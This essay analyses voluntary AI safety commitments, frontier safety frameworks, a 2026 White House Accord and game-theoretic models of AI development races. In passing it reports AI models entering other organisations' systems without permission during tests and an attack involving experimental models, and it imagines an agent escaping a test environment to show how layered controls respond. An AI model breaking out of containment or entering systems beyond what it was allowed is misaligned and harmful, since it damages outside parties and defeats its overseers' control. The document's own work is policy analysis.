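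The 92% score for marking AI content overstates the companies' performance, because only eight of the 16 made models that produce sound or images, and the others received full credit for having nothing to mark. Without this commitment, the overall average would fall from 53% to 47%. On the first four commitments, which bear most directly on severe harm, the companies earned 73 of 192 possible points in the paper's detailed table, or 38%.

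The choice of indicators also affects the ranking. OpenAI finished ahead of Anthropic partly because Anthropic scored zero for addressing society's greatest challenges. If only the first four commitments and public reporting counted, Anthropic would lead by 18 points to 16, out of a possible 19.

The lowest average score is for the security of model weights, which matters a good deal for preventing severe harm because someone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's controls. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 67%, and Amazon and Google 33%. The paper is inconsistent about Palantir, which has a zero in the opening summary and full marks in the detailed table. The average is 17% if Palantir scored zero and 23% if it got full marks. Either way, at least ten companies had published nothing about how they protect their weights that met the test.

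Only seven companies documented any internal red-teaming of their main model. Just two, OpenAI and Anthropic, documented red-teaming for all the dangers listed in the first commitment. They were also the only two to show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, examine their models directly.

### Silence, breach and credit

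A zero in this study means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. The company may still have kept it, because only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, and most of the others could be fully carried out in private. Companies also have a good reason not to describe in detail how they protect model weights, since that would help a thief. But a company can confirm that it has an insider-threat programme without explaining how the programme works, as Anthropic did.

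Public reporting is the exception, because a company that promises to publish something and does not has broken its promise. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which they had a commercial reason to do anyway, but only five published safety evaluations that met the study's test. This is probably the study's best evidence of broken promises, but the researchers scored each company's flagship model as it stood at the end of 2024, and a few of those models may have fallen outside the scope of the commitments.

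Earning a point does not prove good conduct, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company also did something that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child-protection groups, although its end-to-end encryption makes it impossible to detect when people sexually exploit children on its platforms. The study also had to take companies at their word, so it could not have detected misleading assurances like those California now alleges against OpenAI, the top scorer.

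The companies tended to judge themselves more favorably than the researchers did. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted this as public reporting. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting security flaws but did not say that they covered its AI systems. Anthropic did better, keeping a web page that lists each commitment beside the actions it has taken.

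None of this shows whether the commitments changed how companies behaved. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest. Wang and colleagues think the July signers probably scored higher because they already worked in ways that suited the commitments, not because signing early or joining the forum improved their behaviour. Their reason is that both the July and September groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the cut-off.

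No study has shown what the signatories would have done without the promise. Measuring its effect would require comparing the same companies before and after they signed, or comparing them with similar companies that did not sign. For an earlier review in *MIT Technology Review*, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven companies in 2024 what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, and less on sharing information and reporting to the public, which broadly agrees with the later scores. Her review also does not show whether the companies did this work because of their promise to the White House.

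### The Seoul commitments and company frameworks

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, the successor to the one at Bletchley. Nine of them had already made promises to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were xAI and six from outside the United States: Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China.

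There were again eight commitments, but their purpose was narrower. They covered how companies manage severe risks, who is responsible for safety inside the company, and how much outsiders can see. The central promise was that each company would publish a frontier safety framework, its own policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The companies were to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, and the 2023 commitments contained no comparable promise.

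Companies give these policies different names, including "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework", but most rest on an if-then rule. For example, a company might decide that if a model can guide a novice through most of the steps to make a known pathogen, it will not release the model until filters block nearly all requests for such help. A good framework sets in advance both the level of danger that triggers the rule and the protection required, because a company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to decide that its protection is good enough.

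*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examines what these policies commit companies to do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues wrote it at SaferAI, a research group that studies how AI companies manage risk, and published it in December 2025, with later revisions. By their count, 12 companies had published a framework, so at least four of the 16 Seoul signatories had not.

They graded each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they gave a score, the passages that supported it, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. Companies could earn partial credit. On the criterion of having an executive dedicated to risk, Anthropic received 75% because it describes a similar position in detail. Cohere, G42 and Microsoft received 25% for mentioning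 a related role without describing it. The median score on this criterion was zero.

Overall, Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice that any of the 12 had written down on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
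| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The excuse of technical difficulty is weakest there too. Nobody yet knows how to measure every danger in a frontier model, but companies in other industries have long had risk officers and internal auditors. Seven of the 12 AI companies scored zero on internal audit. The peer ceiling is partial evidence against the objection that stronger commitments are impractical, because at least one company has been willing to write down each practice. But it does not show that any company could carry out all of them at once, or that the companies that wrote them down follow them.

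The low scores on analysis matter most for the promise to stop. No company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without a measure that outsiders could use to tell when a model had crossed them. Most frameworks also use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development, and often do not make clear who would decide. On loss of control, companies mostly describe research they hope to do. These policies make it hard to predict when a company would hold back a model, or to prove afterwards that it should have done so.

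Several companies also assess their models' risk relative to competitors' models, so if one company lowers its standards, others may have a reason to lower theirs. Some companies have weakened their frameworks without clearly explaining why.

These grades measure companies' written commitments, not the safety of their models, and a company can raise its grade by rewriting a document. Stelling and colleagues accept that written commitments may not match practice, that they checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement. They also note that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Aviation learned much of what it knows from decades of accidents, and Anthropic's framework, which scored 34% against that standard, could still be a serious piece of work.

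Cohere scored 43% on the White House commitments and 8% on its framework, but the two scores measure different things. The study of the White House commitments measured whether a company did what it had promised, while SaferAI measured whether it had promised enough. A company could follow every word of a vague enough framework and still score badly with SaferAI. The difference matters more now that laws in the EU and California refer to these frameworks, because a regulator that holds a company to its own policy can enforce only what the policy contains.

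### The White House Accord of 2026

The third round of promises followed a summer of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. On 29 September 2026, President Trump met the heads of the leading companies at the White House, and Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a new agreement.

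Trump published the agreement as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the title does not refer specifically to machines far beyond human ability. On the day he published the accord, he also ordered federal agencies to use the term.

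The document has two pages, one of them for signatures. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
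2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose an AI agent escapes a test environment and reaches the internet. The first layer should detect and stop it. If the alarm fails, the internal team should discover the fault and have it repaired. An external auditor might find that the repair does not work and would report this to the board committee, which can require a better one. If the committee does nothing, the Accord provides no further step.

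Large listed companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. But a financial auditor works to published standards and answers to a regulator. The Accord's signatories agreed only to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which leaves the companies to write the rules for their own audits.

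Even so, the second and fourth layers address a real weakness. Duball notes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' security months before the attack on Hugging Face. If the report is right, the company had the warning but no one with both the duty and the power to act on it. Such a warning would be harder to ignore if a team had to follow problems until they were fixed and reported to directors instead of to the managers responsible for the launch.

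The Accord creates no new legal requirement, and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. One reason he gave was that the models are very complex, which makes it "very hard" for somebody to come in and examine them, but the third layer depends on outsiders examining them. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but did not mention the Federal Trade Commission.

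The heads of six companies took on this moral obligation in public, beside a president who has considerable power over their business. Such an obligation can have some effect, but it is not a binding rule.

### The promises of 2023 and 2026 compared

| | White House commitments, 2023 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven at first, 16 in the end | Six |
| Subject | Eight topics, from weapons to watermarks | Controls on frontier models, and checks on those controls |
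| Who checks | Outside experts during red-teaming; nobody for the commitments as a whole | Internal team, external auditor and board committee |
| Who receives the results | The public, for capabilities and safety tests | The board committee |
| Penalty | None | None |
| Relation to law | Meant to last until regulation on the same issues | Accepts that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law |

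The Accord has fewer signatories than before. Amazon and Microsoft, both among the first seven in 2023, did not sign, but xAI did, although it took no part in the earlier White House commitments. The smaller group suits the text better, because the Accord addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models and leaves out climate change and worker training. Wang and colleagues had criticised the 2023 commitments for imposing the same promises on companies with very different roles, including promises about model weights on firms that mostly do not develop models.

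Neither the 2023 commitments nor the Accord sets a standard for what is enough. In 2023 the companies listed in some detail the dangers they would look for, but did not state how hard they would look. The Accord lists fewer dangers and gives more detail on who should be watching. On cyberattacks, one of its clauses is firmer than anything from 2023. The companies had committed to testing what their models could do in cyberattacks, and a company could keep that commitment by testing thoroughly, even if its model later broke into somebody's server. Under the Accord, companies should ensure that their models do not do this in unintended ways, so such a break-in is itself a failure. Outsiders could learn of it without access to the company's files if the victim or the company disclosed it.

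The rest is much looser. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could hire an external evaluator to examine one control on one model for two weeks and call that the third layer. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

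The Accord's biggest improvement on the unmonitored commitments of 2023 is that it adds checks, but these report to the companies themselves. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, points out that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments let the public verify them, for instance through a report six months after signing that lists what each company has done. The Accord adopted outside scrutiny but did not make the results public. Anyone repeating Wang and colleagues' study on the Accord would again have to rely on what the companies chose to publish, and might learn little more than whether a board committee exists and who the auditor is.

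The consequences of a breach have hardly changed. A signatory that falsely claims in public to have an independent auditor could face a deception case, as it could have over a false claim in 2023. The fourth layer may make it easier to prove a Caremark claim against directors, because there would be a record if a committee received a written warning and did nothing. The Accord would give no new legal claim to people whose systems an agent had damaged.

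Commentators disagreed less about the content of the Accord than about what should come next. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, with other questions still unanswered. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the Accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that developers were "moving together as one", but it is harder to tell whether a pledge like this can restrain competing companies than whether they will all sign it.

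Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress was deadlocked over. The companies had also presented their 2023 promises as a stopgap, and when they signed the Accord three years later, Congress had still not passed a law to replace them.

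## The argument that competition undermines voluntary restraint

Most of the companies that signed the White House Accord compete with one another for customers, researchers and computing power. The best-known argument for binding rules is that this competition can undermine even sincere pledges. A company may intend to keep its pledge and still cut corners later because it expects its rivals to.

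### The premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Safety work costs time.
2. Being first pays.
3. Each developer therefore gains by cutting safety work, whatever the others do.
4. A promise without a penalty does not change this.
5. A rule that binds every developer, with a penalty for breach, does.

If this argument is right, voluntary commitments will fail as soon as they become expensive to keep, and even a developer that would rather be careful has a reason to want a law. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit if all showed restraint but each party gains by not doing so.

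Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) gave an early full statement of this reasoning in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while they worked at OpenAI. They argue that careful development means being willing to delay a release or abandon a project, and spending resources on tests, data and research into a system's effects that a company could have used to build something sooner. The first company to market can keep its methods secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and buy up scarce hardware and talent. If one company cuts safety work to move faster, the others can expect to fall behind, which gives them a reason to cut too. The companies may then finish in much the same order as if all had been careful, but with more dangerous systems.

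Drug companies also profit from an early launch, yet they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and wary customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI, where buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is and few laws apply specifically to the technology.

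Askell and colleagues mostly discuss how companies might cooperate, and they do not conclude that governments should simply legislate. They warn that badly designed rules can increase risk and that AI companies can move abroad. But one of their comparisons supports the claim about penalties. The US chemical and nuclear industries both set up schemes to regulate themselves, and observers generally consider the nuclear one more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because a government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose meaningful sanctions.

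The benefit of being first is uncertain. A company that enters a market late can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and it knows more about what customers and regulators want. Some business research finds that the advantages of entering late often outweigh those of entering first. Askell and colleagues accept that this may be true of AI, and they say their paper analyzes more pessimistic scenarios, in which moving first brings at least a moderate advantage.

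### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies are about to release similar models. Each can finish its safety tests or skip them to release sooner. The table gives one company's profit, in arbitrary units, for each combination of choices.

| | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 6 | 2 |
| **Company goes fast** | 8 | 3 |

A company that goes fast earns 8 instead of 6 if its rival is careful, and 3 instead of 2 if its rival also goes fast. Each company therefore goes fast whatever it expects of the other, and both end up with 3 when they could have had 6 if both had been careful. Trust does not solve the problem, because a company that is certain its rival will be careful gains even more by going fast.

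Now suppose a government fines any company 3 for going fast. Against a careful rival, going fast earns 8 − 3 = 5, which is less than the 6 earned by being careful. Against a fast rival, it earns 3 − 3 = 0, which is less than the 2 earned by being careful. Both companies therefore do best by being careful. Each earns 6 and pays no fine, so both are better off than without it.

A pledge works through reputation instead. If breaking it costs a company 0.5 in lost business, going fast still earns 7.5 or 2.5, so the pledge doesn't change what the company does. If breaking it costs 2.5, going fast earns 5.5 or 0.5, and the company keeps its word. In this example, any penalty above 2 is enough, whether it comes from a court or from customers.

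A law can also fall short if the fine is too small. With a fine of 1.5, a company that goes fast earns 6.5 if its rival is careful and 1.5 if its rival also goes fast. Each company then does best by doing the opposite of the other, so one of them will probably skip its tests. A fine of 3 has the same effect if a company thinks it has only a 50% chance of being caught.

The penalty must also cover both companies. If only one of them faces the fine of 3, that company will be careful and earn 2, while its rival will go fast and earn 8. The careful company would have earned 3 if it had never accepted the penalty. A developer therefore has a reason to refuse a strict commitment that its rivals have not made, even if it would welcome the same commitment for everyone.

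The result depends heavily on the payoff of 8 for going fast against a careful rival. Suppose that payoff were only 5, perhaps because the winner would also face a serious risk of disaster. A company would then want to be careful if it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to be careful, so trust would matter a great deal. Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: greater trust, larger shared gains from care, smaller losses for a company that is careful alone, larger shared losses when nobody is careful, and a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, as in this example.

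### How much a race could speed up development

Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, quantified the same reasoning for three developers in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. One developer wins a commercial prize, and the others also keep something of value. A catastrophe caused by any developer's models destroys what all of them stood to gain.

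In Gan's model, safety knowledge builds up with time, so a slower developer knows more about controlling its AI systems when it reaches each level of capability. But it also spends more months with dangerous systems in use. Gan measures the net effect of delay as a change in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>, so a hazard of 1.39 means a 75% probability.

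The decision to wait one more month depends on four quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of developers | 3 |
| r | Monthly discount rate: how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later | 0.25% |
| κ | How strongly the chance of winning the prize depends on arriving early | 0.075 per month |
| π | The prize as a share of everything the developers stand to gain | 0.5 |

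With this κ, a developer one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with about 33% if all three are level.

Suppose one developer waits a month. Its expected payoff falls by about 0.25% because the money comes later, and by another κ(N − 1)π/N = 2.5% because a rival is now more likely to win the prize. The total loss is 2.75%. In return it gets only a third of the safety that a month's delay by all three would bring, because its rivals' models are as dangerous as before. A month of delay must therefore be worth three times 2.75% before a racing developer will accept it. In general, the delay must cut the hazard by at least

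Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%,

which Gan rounds to 8.3%. A common rule that sets one research share for everyone changes the calculation. All three arrive together, so nobody loses ground in the contest for the prize, and the delay makes all their models safer. The industry as a whole should then accept another month if it cuts the hazard by r, or just 0.25%.

The racing threshold is 33 times as high. In terms of probability, a cut of 8.3% would reduce a 75% risk of catastrophe to about 73%, while a cut of 0.25% would barely move it. These are the outcomes that follow:

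| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three developers, but speed does not help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
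| Four or five developers race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule with a 6% risk is drastic because it nearly stops capability research for years. Limiting the delay to one year is easier to imagine as a policy, but it would leave the risk at nearly 50%.

One developer's restraint achieves much less than the common rule. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06% alone, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe then falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the one under the common rule. A voluntary pledge by all three to adopt the common pace would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

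Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed. In the model, the Accord does not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before from going faster. Its audits could lead developers to do more safety work. If all developers in the model raised safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, they would also race harder, putting the remaining 75% into capability research, and the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the same share for safety research and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%.

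Writing the Accord's four layers into law would not change this result, because developers could still choose their own speed. The argument's last premise should therefore say that a rule binding everyone removes the incentive to race only if it governs what companies are competing on. A law on board committees, for example, could be perfectly enforceable without reducing that incentive.

In the model, disclosure could slow all developers to the same pace as a common rule would. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead. Gan points out, however, that real open-source releases come late, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals.

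### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's inputs are scenario assumptions, not measurements. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose the value of κ that would make them do so. Because this pace is built into the model, the results are not evidence that competition causes it. They show how valuable a lead would have to be for developers to race this fast, and what a common rule would then achieve.

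The size of the effect depends a good deal on the assumed danger. Gan repeated the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. A racing developer then accepts a month's delay only if it cuts the hazard by at least 1.7%, which is about seven times the common rule's threshold instead of 33 times. The common rule lowers the risk from 25% to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the assumed risk is below about 12%, or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes developers choose the assumed 50%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5 to 10%, but argues that the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general estimate.

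The model also leaves out much that could matter:

- Developers choose one research share for the whole period and cannot react when a rival speeds up or slows down.
- All developers are alike, and none starts with a lead.
- Safety spending is fixed unless Gan changes it for everyone.
- Income from customers during the takeoff does not count, nor do benefits to consumers or losses to the public.
- Foreign rivals do not appear.
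- Everyone obeys the common rule, and enforcing it costs nothing.

The omission of companies' reactions to one another matters most for the case against voluntary restraint. The two-company example also leaves these reactions out, because each company chooses once and never meets its rival again. Real developers have released model after model for years while watching one another closely.

### When rivals can restrain each other

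In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can at any time change how fast they develop AI. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the companies' top speed. There is no risk of disaster while the leading company's models stay within what safety research can handle. Once they go beyond it, both companies face a risk that grows or stays the same as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

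Whether the companies race depends on how dangerous racing is for them. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed. Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard, and find two cut-offs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race, and no lasting restraint is stable.
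- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing is stable, but so is "pacing", in which the companies keep level with safety research.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and constant racing is not.

If α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half of top speed, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, so racing and pacing are both possible outcomes at a hazard of 0.9. Both companies would earn more if they both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. In one example, a leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down for a while and its rival never does, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once, a small difference that is enough to keep the race going.

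These results contradict the claim that each developer gains by cutting safety whatever the others do. If a disaster would harm the companies enough, a company may prefer to hold back as long as its rival does. One way to keep this arrangement stable is the threat that if either company breaks away, both will race from then on. The developers in Gan's model cannot make such a threat because they never get to respond to each other.

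This kind of restraint fails if safety research starts too far behind, because the leader keeps racing. It also requires that the companies can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh added a delay between building a model internally and deploying it, during which the rival doesn't know about it. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing then survives only if the delay is short enough. If the delay is longer, a company can secretly build a lead that its rival discovers too late to undo. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

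Both companies in the model also know how great the danger is. Real developers disagree about it, so mutual restraint would probably depend on the least worried among them. A company that thinks the risk is tiny will behave as if it were in the racing zone, even if its estimate is wrong.

### Voluntary to join, costly to break

A rule against all risk-taking can also do harm. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) simulates 100 developers that race in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. A developer that skips safety precautions saves money and moves faster, but it may lose everything to a disaster.

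When skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the probability that skipping them causes a disaster. If that probability is above about 78%, developers choose to be careful without any rule. If it is below about 33%, they take the risk, and as a group they are better off for it. Between those values, competition pushes them into risks that they would all be better off avoiding.

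Punishing every developer that skips precautions helps in this middle range, but if the punishment is effective, it also suppresses risk-taking that would have benefited the group. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only in the middle range, but when a technology is new, nobody knows the risk well enough to do that.

Han and colleagues tried a different arrangement, in which two developers could agree before each race to be careful. If one broke the agreement, the other or an outside institution could punish it by slowing it down. A developer that refused to sign faced no punishment, but it could not count on a careful opponent, because developers that signed were mostly careful only with others that had signed. The arrangement worked better than punishing everyone. Developers took risks where the danger was low and were mostly careful where it was high. In the middle range, some developers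 still signed and then skipped their precautions when punishment was weak or costly.

Despite its title, the paper is closer to an argument against pledges such as the White House commitments. Developers in the simulation could choose whether to sign, but those who signed faced a penalty for cheating. The White House commitments carry no such penalty. The finding about over-regulation also has a narrow basis, because a disaster in the model hurts only the developer that took the risk. If it hurt other people too, society would want precautions at lower levels of danger.

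Real companies could try to write such penalties into contracts with one another, but competition law may make this difficult. Agreements between rivals to slow down can look like agreements to restrict supply. Gan notes that even the Accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, although US guidance calls for case-by-case review of joint work on standards. A government rule would spare companies the legal risk of policing each other.

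### How people behave in a race

Models assume that companies calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually choose. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company developing a technology.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so that players could not plan for the finish. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points.

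A winner could still lose all their points to a setback. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds would face a 30% risk.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players in all the groups often chose Unsafe.

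The clearest other pattern the researchers found was that players followed their rivals. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of that player choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, but the evidence for this is weaker, despite the paper's title. In the full analysis, the effect of being ahead was statistically significant only when the researchers also accounted for each player's first move.

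The experiment cannot show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every player had a rival and there was no comparison group without one. Unsafe choices also had a higher payoff in every round, even apart from the prize. The patterns came from a search made after the main predictions had failed, so they need a new test. If they hold up, they could support either side of the argument, because people who copy a rival's risky move may also copy a careful one, and mutual restraint depends on people copying careful moves.

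### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026 the leading developers came close to saying they were caught in a collective action problem. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had just left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). A few days later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. He proposed independent safety evaluations, common standards and global coordination (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Urges AI Industry To Slow Down*, 2026).

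Rival CEOs Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but said the details still needed work.

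By 16 September, the industry was openly divided over a coordinated slowdown, ABC News reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Cheng (2026) noted in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for faster development. Money is one of them. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone had made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with such commitments needs revenue from better models, so a long pause would be very expensive.

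The same paper explains why no company could act on the call alone: "Each company can slow its own pace. None can slow the others." A developer that paused while the rest continued might lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and according to the paper, the world would be no safer. In Gan's model, however, the risk falls from 75% to 57% when one of three developers holds back. Amodei also said that the perceived need to keep a lead over China limited what American companies could agree among themselves.

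The companies' firmest commitment was to give outside evaluators access, rather than to slow development. Amodei promised evaluators permanent access to Anthropic similar to that of employees, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same first step. Both companies began to act within about two months. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR had such access. OpenAI described agreements with four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The Business Times had reported in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) that it was unclear how far the companies would go with new limits on speed. The Accord that several of them signed 17 days after Amodei's call contained no such limits.

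As the argument from competition predicts, several companies say that they would prefer a slower race, and none leaves it. But the episode is weak evidence, because a company gives up nothing by calling for a slowdown that depends on everyone else, so a developer that only wanted to look responsible could have said the same.

The promise to give outside evaluators access may matter more than it seems, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model such evaluators make restraint easier by preventing a company from building up a secret lead. To have that effect, they would need to tell rivals or the public how far the company's internal models have advanced. An evaluator that checks safety controls and keeps the rest confidential would not shorten the delay in detection that makes cheating attractive.

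### The premise that carries the argument

The argument depends most on the claim that each developer gains by cutting safety work, whatever its rivals do. If that is true, simple arithmetic is nearly enough to show that promises will fail when there is no penalty for breaking them, and that a large enough penalty applied to every developer will work. Otherwise, developers may be able to agree on restraint without a law.

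The claim that competition undermines voluntary restraint is false if being first is worth little, for example because customers easily switch to a better model released a few months later. It is also false if developers fear a disaster enough to hold back for their own sake and can quickly tell when a rival speeds up. Even where the claim is true, a voluntary pledge can hold if breaking it would cost a company more in lost business than the company would gain by going faster.

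Outsiders cannot say with confidence how much AI companies value a lead or fear a disaster, but it is easier to judge whether the companies can see each other's progress. The OpenAI models behind the attack on Hugging Face were experimental, so a rival that followed only OpenAI's public releases would have had no reason to know what they could do.

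## The arguments from harm to outsiders, unverifiable claims and revocable promises

Three arguments for binding rules would apply even to a frontier AI developer with no competitors. Its models could still harm people outside the company, outsiders could not check its claims about them, and it could withdraw its promises when they became inconvenient. The argument from competition would not justify regulating such a developer, because it would have no reason to rush. Critics of voluntary commitments add that a private company should not decide how much danger everyone else must accept.

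### A company cannot lose more than it owns

When a developer causes more damage than it can pay for, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the rest. That uncompensated damage is an externality, meaning harm to people who had no part in the decision. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend too little on preventing very large harms.

Suppose a safety measure costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion harm by 0.1 percentage points, and the developer has $20 billion to lose.

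- Value to society: 0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million
- Value to the developer: 0.1% × $20 billion = $20 million

After paying for the measure, society would be $50 million better off, but the developer would be $30 million worse off. Its managers could reject the measure without ill will, just by looking after their shareholders. The measure is worth buying for society if it cuts the risk by more than 0.05 points, but for the developer only if it cuts the risk by more than 0.25 points. The developer will therefore skip every measure whose cut falls between those two figures.

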